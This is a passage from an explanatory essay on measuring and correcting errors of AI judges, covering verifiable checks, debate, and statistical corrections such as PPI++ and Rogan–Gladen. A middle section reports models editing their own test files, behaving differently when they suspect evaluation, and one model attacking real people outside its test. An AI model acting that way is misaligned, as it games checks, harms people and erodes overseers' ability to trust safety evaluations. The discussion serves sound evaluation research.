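None of this would matter much if a judge could check answers it couldn't produce, and for some problems this is clearly possible. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 by multiplying. Zhou and colleagues also give the example of convex optimisation, where a solver can supply a certificate along with its solution. If a delivery plan costs £1,000, the certificate proves that no valid plan costs less, and a reader can check that proof without searching through other plans.

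Checking the factors or the certificate requires no skill at solving the problem. More importantly for comparing systems, the check has the same error rates for every author, because the product of the factors is correct or incorrect regardless of whether a student or the strongest available model proposed them.

Formal proofs extend this to much harder mathematics. In a language such as Lean, the author writes each step so that a small program can check it against fixed rules. The program accepts any valid proof, regardless of its length, its source, or how persuasive it sounds. A reader still has to judge whether the formal statement means what people intended, because the program will also accept a valid proof of a slightly different theorem.

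Executable tests do something similar for software but give a weaker guarantee. A program runs on chosen inputs and passes if it produces the expected outputs. The same tests apply to every system's code, but they cover only the cases their author thought of. If one system's bugs fall mainly in untested cases, the tests will have lower specificity for that system. Training can create such a difference, as it did in Redwood Research's experiment, where models learned to edit their own test files.

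Most tasks given to AI judges have neither kind of check. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that, by default, a judge often solves the problem again even when checking the answer would be easier, so its judgment is still limited by its ability to solve the problem. To benefit from easy checking, the developer usually has to ask the system being judged for something checkable, such as a certificate, a formal proof or a program with a clear specification.

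### Weak judges and debate

Debate is meant to make ordinary answers easier to check. Two capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides which is right. Ideally, each debater points out flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In direct question answering, the judge decides alone. Weaker language models stood in for human judges throughout.

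Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. This mainly shows that hearing the other side protects a judge from a one-sided case. The comparison with a judge working alone is more relevant to whether debate extends what the judge can do. In that comparison, debate helped when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The results were mixed on mathematics, logic and programming, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable.

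It is easier to make up for a judge's lack of information than for its lack of ability. When the question is about a passage, a debater can quote the sentence that settles it, and the judge only has to read the quote. In a mathematical dispute, the judge may have to follow reasoning that it was too weak to produce itself.

Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend, and the judge then accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, though the improvement was smaller than in earlier studies. One would predict the opposite from the falling specificity in *Variation in Verification*, but the two findings are compatible because a more capable debater also faces a more capable opponent looking for its mistakes. An ordinary judge has no such help.

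A later study by Engels and colleagues (2025), cited in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, examines how oversight changes as the capability gap grows. It treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a more capable system, and rates both on an Elo-like scale. The games included debate, a social deduction game and a search for planted flaws in code. Oversight became less likely to succeed as the system's advantage increased, but overseers coped with a large gap much better in debate than in the other games. The size of the gap a judge can handle therefore depends a good deal on the procedure, and a single estimate of the judge's ability would not predict it.

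Researchers can measure success in games like these only because the winners are known. The results may not carry over to harder cases, where nobody can tell afterwards whether the weaker judge was right.

### Safety tests that the system recognises

Safety evaluations use AI judges to assess conduct as well as correctness. A developer puts a model in an artificial situation, such as one in which breaking a rule would help it finish a task, and a judge checks what it does. The developer then treats the result as evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. This works only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would elsewhere, which may be more true of some models than others.

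The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which one AI model monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

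In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of episodes whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The figure does not show how often the model was convinced that it was being evaluated, or how often considering the possibility changed its behaviour.

The effect on a comparison is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of test episodes in which a model suspects a test, t its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and b its rate when it does not. Then

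measured rate = s × t + (1 − s) × b

Suppose two models both behave badly 10 per cent of the time when they don't suspect a test and 2 per cent of the time when they do. If one model suspects a test in 30 per cent of episodes, its measured rate of bad behaviour is 7.6 per cent. If the other suspects a test in 96 per cent, its measured rate is 2.3 per cent. The second model looks more than three times safer, although the two would behave identically in use. An evaluator that scored every episode correctly would give the same misleading result, because the error arises before scoring.

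A model that believes it is being tested could instead behave worse, taking risks because it thinks nobody can be hurt. AISI investigated a possible case after a security incident in July 2026, when an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people outside its assigned test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, with invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

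A model's stated belief that it is in a test is not a good reason to disregard its bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model suspects a test, because it could come from the model's usual habits or from the suspicion, and the record of what the model did may look the same either way.

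Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested influences its behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during an automated audit, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of the test appears connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

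The increase suggests that the same audit may be less informative for Mythos 5.2 than for its predecessors, but it is hard to know by how much. cheema points out that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the size or direction of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. In the formula's terms, we have some information about s and very little about the difference between t and b. The judge that assigns the scores could also be better at finding awareness in some models than in others, in which case part of the increase might come from the measurement.

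Evaluators face a related problem when they check a detector for bad behaviour. AISI tested its automated cheating detector on examples that people had found by hand, and reasonably treats its counts as lower bounds because the detector may miss some cases. People could recognise those examples, so the detector may catch a larger share of them than of cheating that is hard for both people and programs to notice. If newer models cheat in less obvious ways, the gap between the count and the true number will grow even if the detector stays the same.

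Such doubts affect published conclusions about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning goals or behaviour that people did not intend, is low. It lists as a limitation that awareness of testing may be more common than Anthropic believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this part of the report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

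That doubt affects how much a reassuring result should lower someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose someone puts the chance of a high risk at 20 per cent before seeing the report, and the methods would correctly report a low risk 95 per cent of the time when it is low. If they would wrongly report a low risk 25 per cent of the time when it is high, a reassuring result lowers the estimate from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent. If they would do so 75 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 16 per cent.

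The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. The reviewers state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. The review also predates Mythos 5.2. Their agreement depended mainly on limited capabilities, so it doesn't automatically extend to a more capable model that passes the same tests.

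## Correcting the error with human labels for each system

A judge's error rates on older systems may not hold for a new one, so the most direct remedy is to measure the judge's error on the new system. People label a small random sample of that system's outputs, and the judge scores the same sample. The judge's average minus the human average estimates how far the judge overrates or underrates the system. Subtracting this difference from the judge's average on the large unlabelled set gives a corrected score.

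### Subtracting the average error

Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 124 of them good, or 62 per cent. The judge passes 147 of the same 200, or 73.5 per cent, so on this sample it is 11.5 points too generous. On 50,000 other outputs from the system, which nobody has labelled, it passes 75.75 per cent. The corrected score is 75.75 − 11.5 = 64.25 per cent. The 200 outputs that have both a human label and a verdict from the judge form the calibration set, and in general

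corrected score = judge's average on unlabelled outputs − (judge's average on calibration set − human average on calibration set)

This estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples one might have drawn is the system's true accuracy θ. If p is the judge's expected pass rate for this system, then

expected corrected score = p − (p − θ)

= θ

The pass rate p cancels whatever its value, so the correction works however bad the judge is, even if it favours its own model, misses most mistakes or passes everything. The proof assumes only that the human labels are correct and that the calibration set comes from the same source as the unlabelled outputs. If every system gets its own correction, unequal errors no longer bias the ranking, though two systems can still end up in the wrong order by chance.

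A bad judge still costs precision. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for a pass/fail judge. When the judge has scored a very large number of outputs, only the calibration set contributes noticeably. With n labelled outputs,

variance = (share of wrong verdicts − (p − θ)²) / n

An estimate from the human labels alone would have variance θ(1 − θ)/n, so the correction helps only if the judge's errors vary less from output to output than the labels do.

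### How much weight to give the judge

To avoid losing precision with a poor judge, we can use only part of its information:

corrected score = human average on calibration set + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled outputs − judge's average on calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is the earlier formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. It is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, because the expected difference between the judge's two averages is zero. In the example, the judge passed 75.75 per cent of the unlabelled outputs but 73.5 per cent of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample happened to be slightly worse than usual. The formula therefore raises the human figure of 62 per cent slightly, by an amount that depends on λ.

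The λ with the smallest variance is

λ = covariance of labels and verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of verdicts)

where N is the number of unlabelled outputs. For a pass/fail judge and a very large N, this has a simple meaning. It is the share of passed outputs that are good minus the share of failed outputs that are good.

System B in the earlier ranking example has an accuracy of 0.65, and its judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. About 81.5 per cent of the outputs the judge passes are good, as are 13.4 per cent of those it fails. The best λ is the difference between these shares, about 0.68. The squared correlation between labels and verdicts, ρ², equals λ times Youden's J, or 0.68 × 0.55 = 0.375. With the best λ, the correction reduces the variance by exactly this share. The 200 labels then give the same precision as 200/(1 − 0.375) = 320 labels without a judge, and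 the margin of error shrinks from 6.6 points to 5.2. With λ = 1, they would be equivalent to only about 283 labels.

More verdicts from the judge soon add little precision. With verdicts on 2,000 unlabelled outputs, the 200 human labels give an estimate as precise as 303 human labels would give alone. With 20,000 unlabelled outputs, the equivalent number rises only to 318.

With 200 labels for each of the two systems in that ranking example, the corrected scores would rank the better system first about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent using the labels alone. The judge's uncorrected scores would almost always rank the worse system first.

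### From control variates to prediction-powered inference

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) takes this method from control variates, a technique for making simulations more precise. The technique uses a second, related quantity whose true average is already known. If that quantity's average in the sample is too high or too low, the sample average of the quantity of interest is probably off too, and one can adjust it. In an evaluation, the second quantity is the metric's score, which is easy enough to compute on every output.

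They tested it with about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. With the word-based and similarity metrics of the time, the saving in human labels was only 7 to 13 per cent. Weak correlation was one reason, and disagreement between raters was another. Let γ be the variance between raters judging the same output, divided by the variance in quality between outputs. Then

labels needed without the metric / labels needed with it = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

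where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average human judgment. For the overall quality of summaries γ was 1, so even a perfect metric could have saved only half of the labels. When raters instead edited each summary until it was good, and the researchers counted the edits, γ fell to 0.36. That raises the ceiling to a factor of 3.8, although an edited summary cost about 40 cents and a rating 15.

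The saving also depended on the system. Word-based metrics correlated better with human judgment for systems that copied their answers from the source text.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the same idea for scientists who have a few careful measurements and many machine predictions, for example in astronomy or protein research. For a simple average their estimate is the λ = 1 formula, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator. The paper extends it to medians and regression coefficients and supplies confidence intervals that make no assumptions about how the predictions arise. For an average, the 95 per cent interval is

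corrected score ± 1.96 × √(variance of judge's errors / n + variance of judge's scores / N)

In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) added the weight λ, which the method estimates from the data, and introduced faster algorithms. They proved that with enough labels the result is at least as precise as using the labels alone. In simulations comparing two models in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, the method's 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap about as often as they should, even with very weak judges.

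Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied PPI++ to the evaluation of AI models. In one test they estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automated score. This works because the calibration set measures overconfidence like any other error. With the automated scores added, the labels were as informative as about 50 per cent more labels used alone. The gain was also up to 50 per cent in a test that used GPT-4 as a judge to estimate GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate on Chatbot Arena data. By the same logic, a company can let a model judge its own outputs if the company labels a random sample of them and applies the correction.

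### Very small calibration sets

PPI++ is guaranteed to do no worse than labels alone only in the limit of many labels. The method has to estimate λ from the calibration set, and a poor estimate adds noise. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, PPI++ improves on labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.07 with 200. The judge in the example above, with a correlation of 0.61, easily exceeds both, but using a nearly uninformative judge would make a small evaluation less accurate than using the labels alone.

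Estimating λ from the same labels as the score also introduces a slight bias. For a pass/fail judge with a very large unlabelled set, Mani and colleagues' formula for this bias reduces to λ(2p − 1)/n. The bias is less than 0.2 points in the 200-label example and about 1.8 points with 20 labels, much less than the standard error of 8.4 points with 20 labels.

Confidence intervals are a bigger concern. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels, the usual PPI++ intervals contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time, less often than intervals based on labels alone. Splitting the labels in half and using each half to choose λ for the other removes the bias and brings the intervals closer to their stated coverage, but with 20 labels it raises the required correlation to 0.35.

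*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb based on simulations. Arawjo's software reports nothing with fewer than 15 labels. He considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. At those values, each human label is as informative as 1.67 and 1.25 labels, respectively, would be without the judge. The judge in the 200-label example falls just short of the 0.4 threshold, but it still replaces 120 labels, which could save a lot of money if the labellers are doctors.

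Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction because agreement is high. He ran significance tests on raw judge scores and found that, for many numerical agreement measures, false positives were most common at agreement levels usually called "almost perfect". This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, even a small difference in its bias between systems becomes statistically significant.

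### Why correction saves at most half of the labels for strong systems

So far, correction has saved less than half of the human labels in every case. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that it cannot save more than half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, however many outputs the judge scores.

The theorem applies when human labels and verdicts are both pass/fail, the labelled outputs are a random sample, and the method is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the prompts. The judge's accuracy, meaning the share of this system's outputs on which it agrees with the human labels, must also lie between one half and the system's own accuracy θ. Under the sampling conditions, Dorner and colleagues also proved that no unbiased method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ, so a different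 unbiased formula would not get around the limit.

The next table shows how a stronger system affects a judge whose sensitivity stays at 0.90 and specificity at 0.80. The last two columns show how many labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| System's accuracy | Judge's accuracy | Best λ | Value of 200 labels, λ = 1 | Value of 200 labels, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 339 | 396 |
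| 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 323 | 385 |
| 0.85 | 0.885 | 0.55 | 228 | 324 |
| 0.95 | 0.895 | 0.28 | 97 | 250 |

Only the last row meets the theorem's condition. In that row, the system makes 5 mistakes per 100 outputs and the judge makes more than 10. To correct the judge, we have to estimate how often it is wrong in each direction, which is harder than counting the system's few mistakes directly. With λ = 1, using the judge gives a worse estimate than ignoring it.

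A short calculation shows why the limit is two. Let a be the judge's accuracy. Its bias p − θ cannot be larger than its share of wrong verdicts, 1 − a. With λ = 1, the variance from each label is therefore at least

(1 − a) − (1 − a)² = a(1 − a)

With labels alone, the variance per label is θ(1 − θ). Since a lies between one half and θ, a(1 − a) is at least as large, so subtracting the judge's full average error never gives a lower variance than using labels alone.

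As λ increases from 0, the variance follows a parabola, falling until λ reaches its best value and returning to its starting level at twice that value. If the variance at λ = 1 is at least its starting level, the best λ is at most one half. For a judge that is better than useless, ρ² equals the best λ times J, and J is at most 1. So ρ² is also at most one half, and the judge increases the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ½) = 2.

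A judge gets close to this limit only if its mistakes are mostly rejecting good outputs rather than passing bad ones. Suppose a system gets 5 of 100 outputs wrong, and the judge rejects those 5 along with 5 good ones. The judge is then as accurate as the system, and 200 human labels are worth 380. If the judge instead passed all 100 outputs, it would be just as accurate but would save no labels. The judge discussed earlier, which caught only 17 per cent of a strong system's mistakes, would save almost none. With the accuracy of 0.80 and sensitivity of 0.95 assumed there, 200 labels would be worth 207.

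### Tests of the limit and ways around it

Dorner and colleagues used real data to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often far below two, even when a strong model such as GPT-4 judged a weaker one. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging six chatbots, some factors came close to two but none reached it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

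These experiments used models released in 2024 or earlier, but the theorem also applies to newer models when the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

The limit is higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If the judge makes only ε times as many mistakes as the system, the largest possible factor is 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many could make each label worth up to four. The actual saving can be much smaller. In the 200-label example, the judge is wrong on 17 per cent of outputs and the system on 35 per cent, which puts the limit at about four, but the actual factor is 1.6.

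Dorner and colleagues also let the judge report the probability that an answer is correct instead of a pass/fail verdict, which preserves information about its uncertainty. In their MMLU test with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using probabilities always increased the saving in human labels. The saving from PPI++ is still limited to a factor of two under a similar condition on the judge's accuracy. It stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 per cent less accurate than the judge.

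Another option is to correct each subject separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged Claude or Llama 3.1 405B, both more accurate than GPT-4, the factor was below two in all 57 MMLU subjects. When Claude and Llama judged GPT-4 instead, the factor exceeded two in only six subjects for Claude and one for Llama.

The clearest way around the limit is to choose tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as writing formal proofs. Training a specialised evaluator could also help where there are enough human labels. But the theorem will usually apply when a general AI judge grades open-ended work by a model as capable as itself.

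### Search rankings

Some evaluations combine many small judgments into one score. For example, Precision@K measures the share of a search engine's top K results for a query that are relevant. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extends PPI++ to this case, where people label individual results but the score is calculated for the whole query.

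The judge gives a probability that each of the top K results is relevant. Divekar's method averages Precision@K over every possible combination of relevant and irrelevant results, weighting each combination by its probability. For K = 4 there are 16 combinations. The method assumes that the results are relevant independently of each other, which is doubtful when two results are near duplicates. This assumption doesn't affect the expected Precision@K, which is the average of the K probabilities either way. It would matter for a score that depends on which results are relevant together, such as whether at least one result is relevant.

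Divekar tested the method on ESCI, a public set of shopping queries, with 30 labelled queries and 60,000 that only the judge had scored. With Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, the standard error of Precision@4 fell from 4.45 points to 3.50, about what 48 labelled queries would give without the judge. With the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, it fell to 3.86, equivalent to about 40 labelled queries.

Judging the 60,000 queries cost $946 with Sonnet and $79 with Haiku, or roughly $50 and $8 for each labelled query replaced, so Sonnet might not have been worth the money. But Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same precision as 60,000. Judging 3,000 with Sonnet would cost about $47, or less than $3 per labelled query replaced.

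Divekar, who works at Amazon, also reports a commercial use. The method ranked three versions of a search system using 100 human labels and 8,400 judged queries, and a live test with customers confirmed the order. The winning version raised daily sales by 4.07 per cent. The judge alone could not separate the versions, which Divekar attributes to its overrating all of them similarly. Similar overrating would leave the gaps between the versions unchanged, so the judge probably also narrowed those gaps. This one result is encouraging, but a random guess would have a one in six chance of getting the order right.

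### When the calibration set does not match

The correction is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased if the calibration set differs from the outputs being scored. Suppose half of a system's answers are short and half are long. People would pass 75 per cent of the short ones and 55 per cent of the long ones, while the judge passes 79 and 72.5 per cent. The system's accuracy is therefore 65 per cent, and the judge's overall pass rate is 75.75 per cent. If the labellers save time by taking only short answers, the measured error is 4 points instead of 10.75, and the corrected score with λ = 1 is about 72 per cent. The confidence interval would not reflect this bias, since it accounts only for chance.

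The safest approach is to draw the calibration set at random from the outputs that the judge will score. Labels from last month may no longer match the current outputs if users have started asking different questions, a risk that Divekar mentions. If a system writes 20 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, people should label the outputs it kept, because random candidates would not show how much selection inflates the score.

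The correction also needs labels that were not used to develop the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the model making the predictions is independent of the labelled data. If a developer rewrites the judge's prompt until it agrees with the 200 labels, the judge will be more accurate on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. Arawjo notes that tools for building AI judges rarely separate the labels used to improve a judge from those used to validate it.

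### When the human labels are wrong

The correction moves the judge's score towards the average human label, so it also reproduces any consistent error in the labels. Suppose raters fail 10 per cent of good answers and pass 10 per cent of bad ones. A system with an accuracy of 0.65 will get a corrected score of about 0.62, however many labels people provide. If one system's confident style fools the raters more often, their errors will differ between systems, as a judge's can, and bias the corrected ranking.

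Such errors are common enough to matter. Chaganty and colleagues asked people to check the human-written reference answers in MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset, and they judged only 73.5 per cent correct. The researchers inspected 30 of the rejected answers and agreed with about 95 per cent of those rejections.

Researchers can treat cheap crowdworker ratings as another automated score and correct them with a smaller number of expert labels. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem then applies to the crowdworkers too. If the crowdworkers' majority verdict is less accurate than the system they rate, their ratings can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. On questions that only a few specialists can answer, neither AI judges nor crowdworkers can replace most of the specialists' work.

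### The cost of labelling every new system

Each system needs its own calibration set, so 200 labels for each of 20 systems comes to 4,000. Using the same prompts for every system doesn't reduce that number, because people still have to read each system's answers.

Close comparisons need far more labels. If two systems are both right about 70 per cent of the time and answer separate samples of questions, a two-point lead exceeds the margin of error only with about 4,000 labels per system. A judge that achieves the full factor-of-two saving would reduce this to about 2,000. Giving both systems the same questions can help, because some of the luck in drawing hard or easy questions cancels out. Dorner and colleagues derive weights that minimise the variance of the estimated gap between two systems, but these weights differ from pair to pair, so comparisons among three or more systems can contradict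 each other, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

A developer also cannot assume that a judge that saved labels on one system will save them on the next. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions with a J of 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. Since ρ² cannot exceed J, the judge could make each label worth at most 1.6 times as much for Qwen and 1.1 times as much for Gemma. The developer would have to pay for labels on both models to find this out.

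## Correcting with borrowed calibration or no human labels

Labelling outputs from every new system is expensive. Shared calibration measures a judge's error rates once and uses them to correct every system's scores, assuming the rates are the same on every system. Other methods use no human labels and try to infer a judge's errors from the verdicts alone. Both approaches save labels by assuming something about the judge that nobody has checked on the new system.

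### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The standard formula for shared calibration comes from epidemiology. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A judge's expected pass rate is p = (1 − q0) + J·θ, and solving for the true accuracy gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / J

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 gave a pass rate of 0.69 to a system with a true accuracy of 0.70. The formula recovers that true accuracy: (0.69 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70.

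Lee and colleagues propose this correction for AI judges because it stays valid when the new system is better or worse than the one people labelled. Subtracting the judge's average error is not valid in that case. The judge in the example underrates the 70 per cent system by one point but gives a pass rate of 41 per cent to a system that is right only 30 per cent of the time. Adding one point would put that system at 42 per cent, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30.

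The guarantee holds if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct, which for a pass/fail judge means equal error rates on the labelled and new data. Lee and colleagues find this assumption reasonable because developers normally use the same judge and prompt on both sets. But the same judge can still respond differently to two systems' writing. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, but this helps only with features the developer has thought to measure.

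In their test on Chatbot Arena, they calibrated the judge separately for each of six models, using a tenth of that model's labelled comparisons, and corrected the model's win rate on the rest. The bias fell close to zero, and the 95 per cent intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99 per cent of the time. This confirms that the formula works with system-specific calibration, but does not settle whether error rates carry over between systems.

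However, the Rogan–Gladen formula often makes poor use of human labels from the system being evaluated. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, J has to be at least 0.71 for the corrected score to be more precise than the human labels alone, even when the system's accuracy is 50 per cent, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues placed on this scale was good enough on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1-mini was on the easier AlpacaEval questions. PPI++ makes better use of these labels, so the main reason to choose Rogan–Gladen is to reuse a judge's error rates on other systems.

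### Applying one system's error rates to another

In the ranking example, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 on system A, but 0.95 and 0.60 on system B. Suppose people have labelled only A's outputs.

| | True accuracy | Raw score | Corrected with its own error rates | Corrected with A's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| System B | 0.65 | 0.7575 | 0.65 | 0.796 |
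| B's lead over A | −0.05 | +0.0675 | −0.05 | +0.096 |

The correction makes the comparison worse. B's false lead grows from 6.75 points to 9.6, although A's own score is now exactly right.

If the raw scores rank two systems in the wrong order, correcting both with the same calibration cannot fix the ranking. When both corrections use the same q0 and J, the q0 terms cancel in the difference, and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Because J is positive, the system that leads before the correction also leads after it.

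The size of the error follows from the amount D that B's different error rates add to its raw score, which is 0.1025 here:

error in B's corrected score = D / J_A = 0.1025 / 0.70 = 0.146

The correction has to divide differences in pass rates by J because a judge's pass rate rises by only J points for each point of true accuracy. This enlarges a difference caused by unequal errors just as much as a real difference in quality, by a factor of 1.4 when J is 0.70 and 5 when J is 0.20.

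If the unequal errors favour the worse system, shared calibration brings the estimated gap closer to the truth only when the raw scores already rank the two systems correctly. The condition for both is that D is smaller than J times the true gap.

Changing the formula does not help. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler considers a version of PPI++ that starts from the human average on one system and adjusts it by λ times the difference in pass rates between that system and a new one. This estimate is unbiased only if λ equals 1/J, which makes it identical to Rogan–Gladen. When there are labels from each system, PPI++ instead uses a λ that shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge has no effect on the estimate.

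### A test on MMLU-Pro

Fiedler compared two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on four subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

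Fiedler treated Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma as a new model without any, so shared calibration applied the judge's error rates on Qwen to both. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models. The gaps in the table are Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's.

| Subject | J on Gemma | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared calibration | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
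| Biology | 0.094 | 0.382 | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Mathematics | 0.397 | 0.516 | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Law | 0.142 | 0.184 | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
| Engineering | 0.342 | 0.446 | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |

In biology, Gemma was almost five points better than Qwen, but the judge's raw scores put it nearly 13 points behind. Shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. Because that interval excludes zero, it would have given a reader no reason to doubt that Qwen was better.

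The cause was a large difference in the judge's sensitivity. It passed 98.8 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6 per cent of Gemma's. By the error formula above, correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's rates should make it about 46 points too low. The actual estimate was 24.4 per cent, about 52 points below the true accuracy of 76.6 per cent.

A preference for related models does not explain this, because Fiedler's other judge, Gemma 4 31B, is from the same family as Gemma 3 and also passed only 74.6 per cent of Gemma 3's correct biology answers. The way Gemma 3 wrote those answers may have led both judges to reject them. The labels could also explain part of the difference, since the answer key marks the final letter while the judge marks the reasoning. If a model reached the right letter by bad reasoning and the judge rejected the answer, that would count as a wrong rejection.

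PPI++ ranked the models correctly in biology but estimated Gemma's lead at three times its true size, and its interval, from 0.059 to 0.237, just missed the true value. The calibration set was a random third of the questions, so an unlucky draw is the most likely explanation. The Rogan–Gladen formula, applied with each model's own error rates, required twice as many labels and estimated the lead at −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. J on Gemma was so close to zero that the formula magnified the sampling error enough to make the result useless.

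In all eight comparisons (four subjects, each with two judges), shared calibration estimated the gap between the two models less accurately than the raw scores did. These were hard cases because Fiedler chose two models of similar ability, so even small differences in error rates outweighed the true gaps.

Li found a milder version of the same problem with coding agents. Applying one agent's error rates to another raised the average error in their comparison from 4.3 to 6.7 points. This was less accurate than using raw scores in 58 per cent of 180 comparisons and more accurate in the rest, but a developer without labels for both agents could not have known which comparisons it would improve.

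### Checking J and ΔJ

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each system and the difference between the two values, ΔJ, before relying on a corrected comparison. A low J means any correction will be unstable. A ΔJ clearly different from zero means the systems should not share error rates. Both warning signs appeared in biology, where ΔJ was −0.289 with an interval from −0.456 to −0.125.

They were much weaker in mathematics. The judge was reasonably good on both models, and the interval for ΔJ, from −0.253 to +0.016, included zero. Shared calibration still gave a gap of −0.089 between two practically equal models, with an interval that excluded zero.

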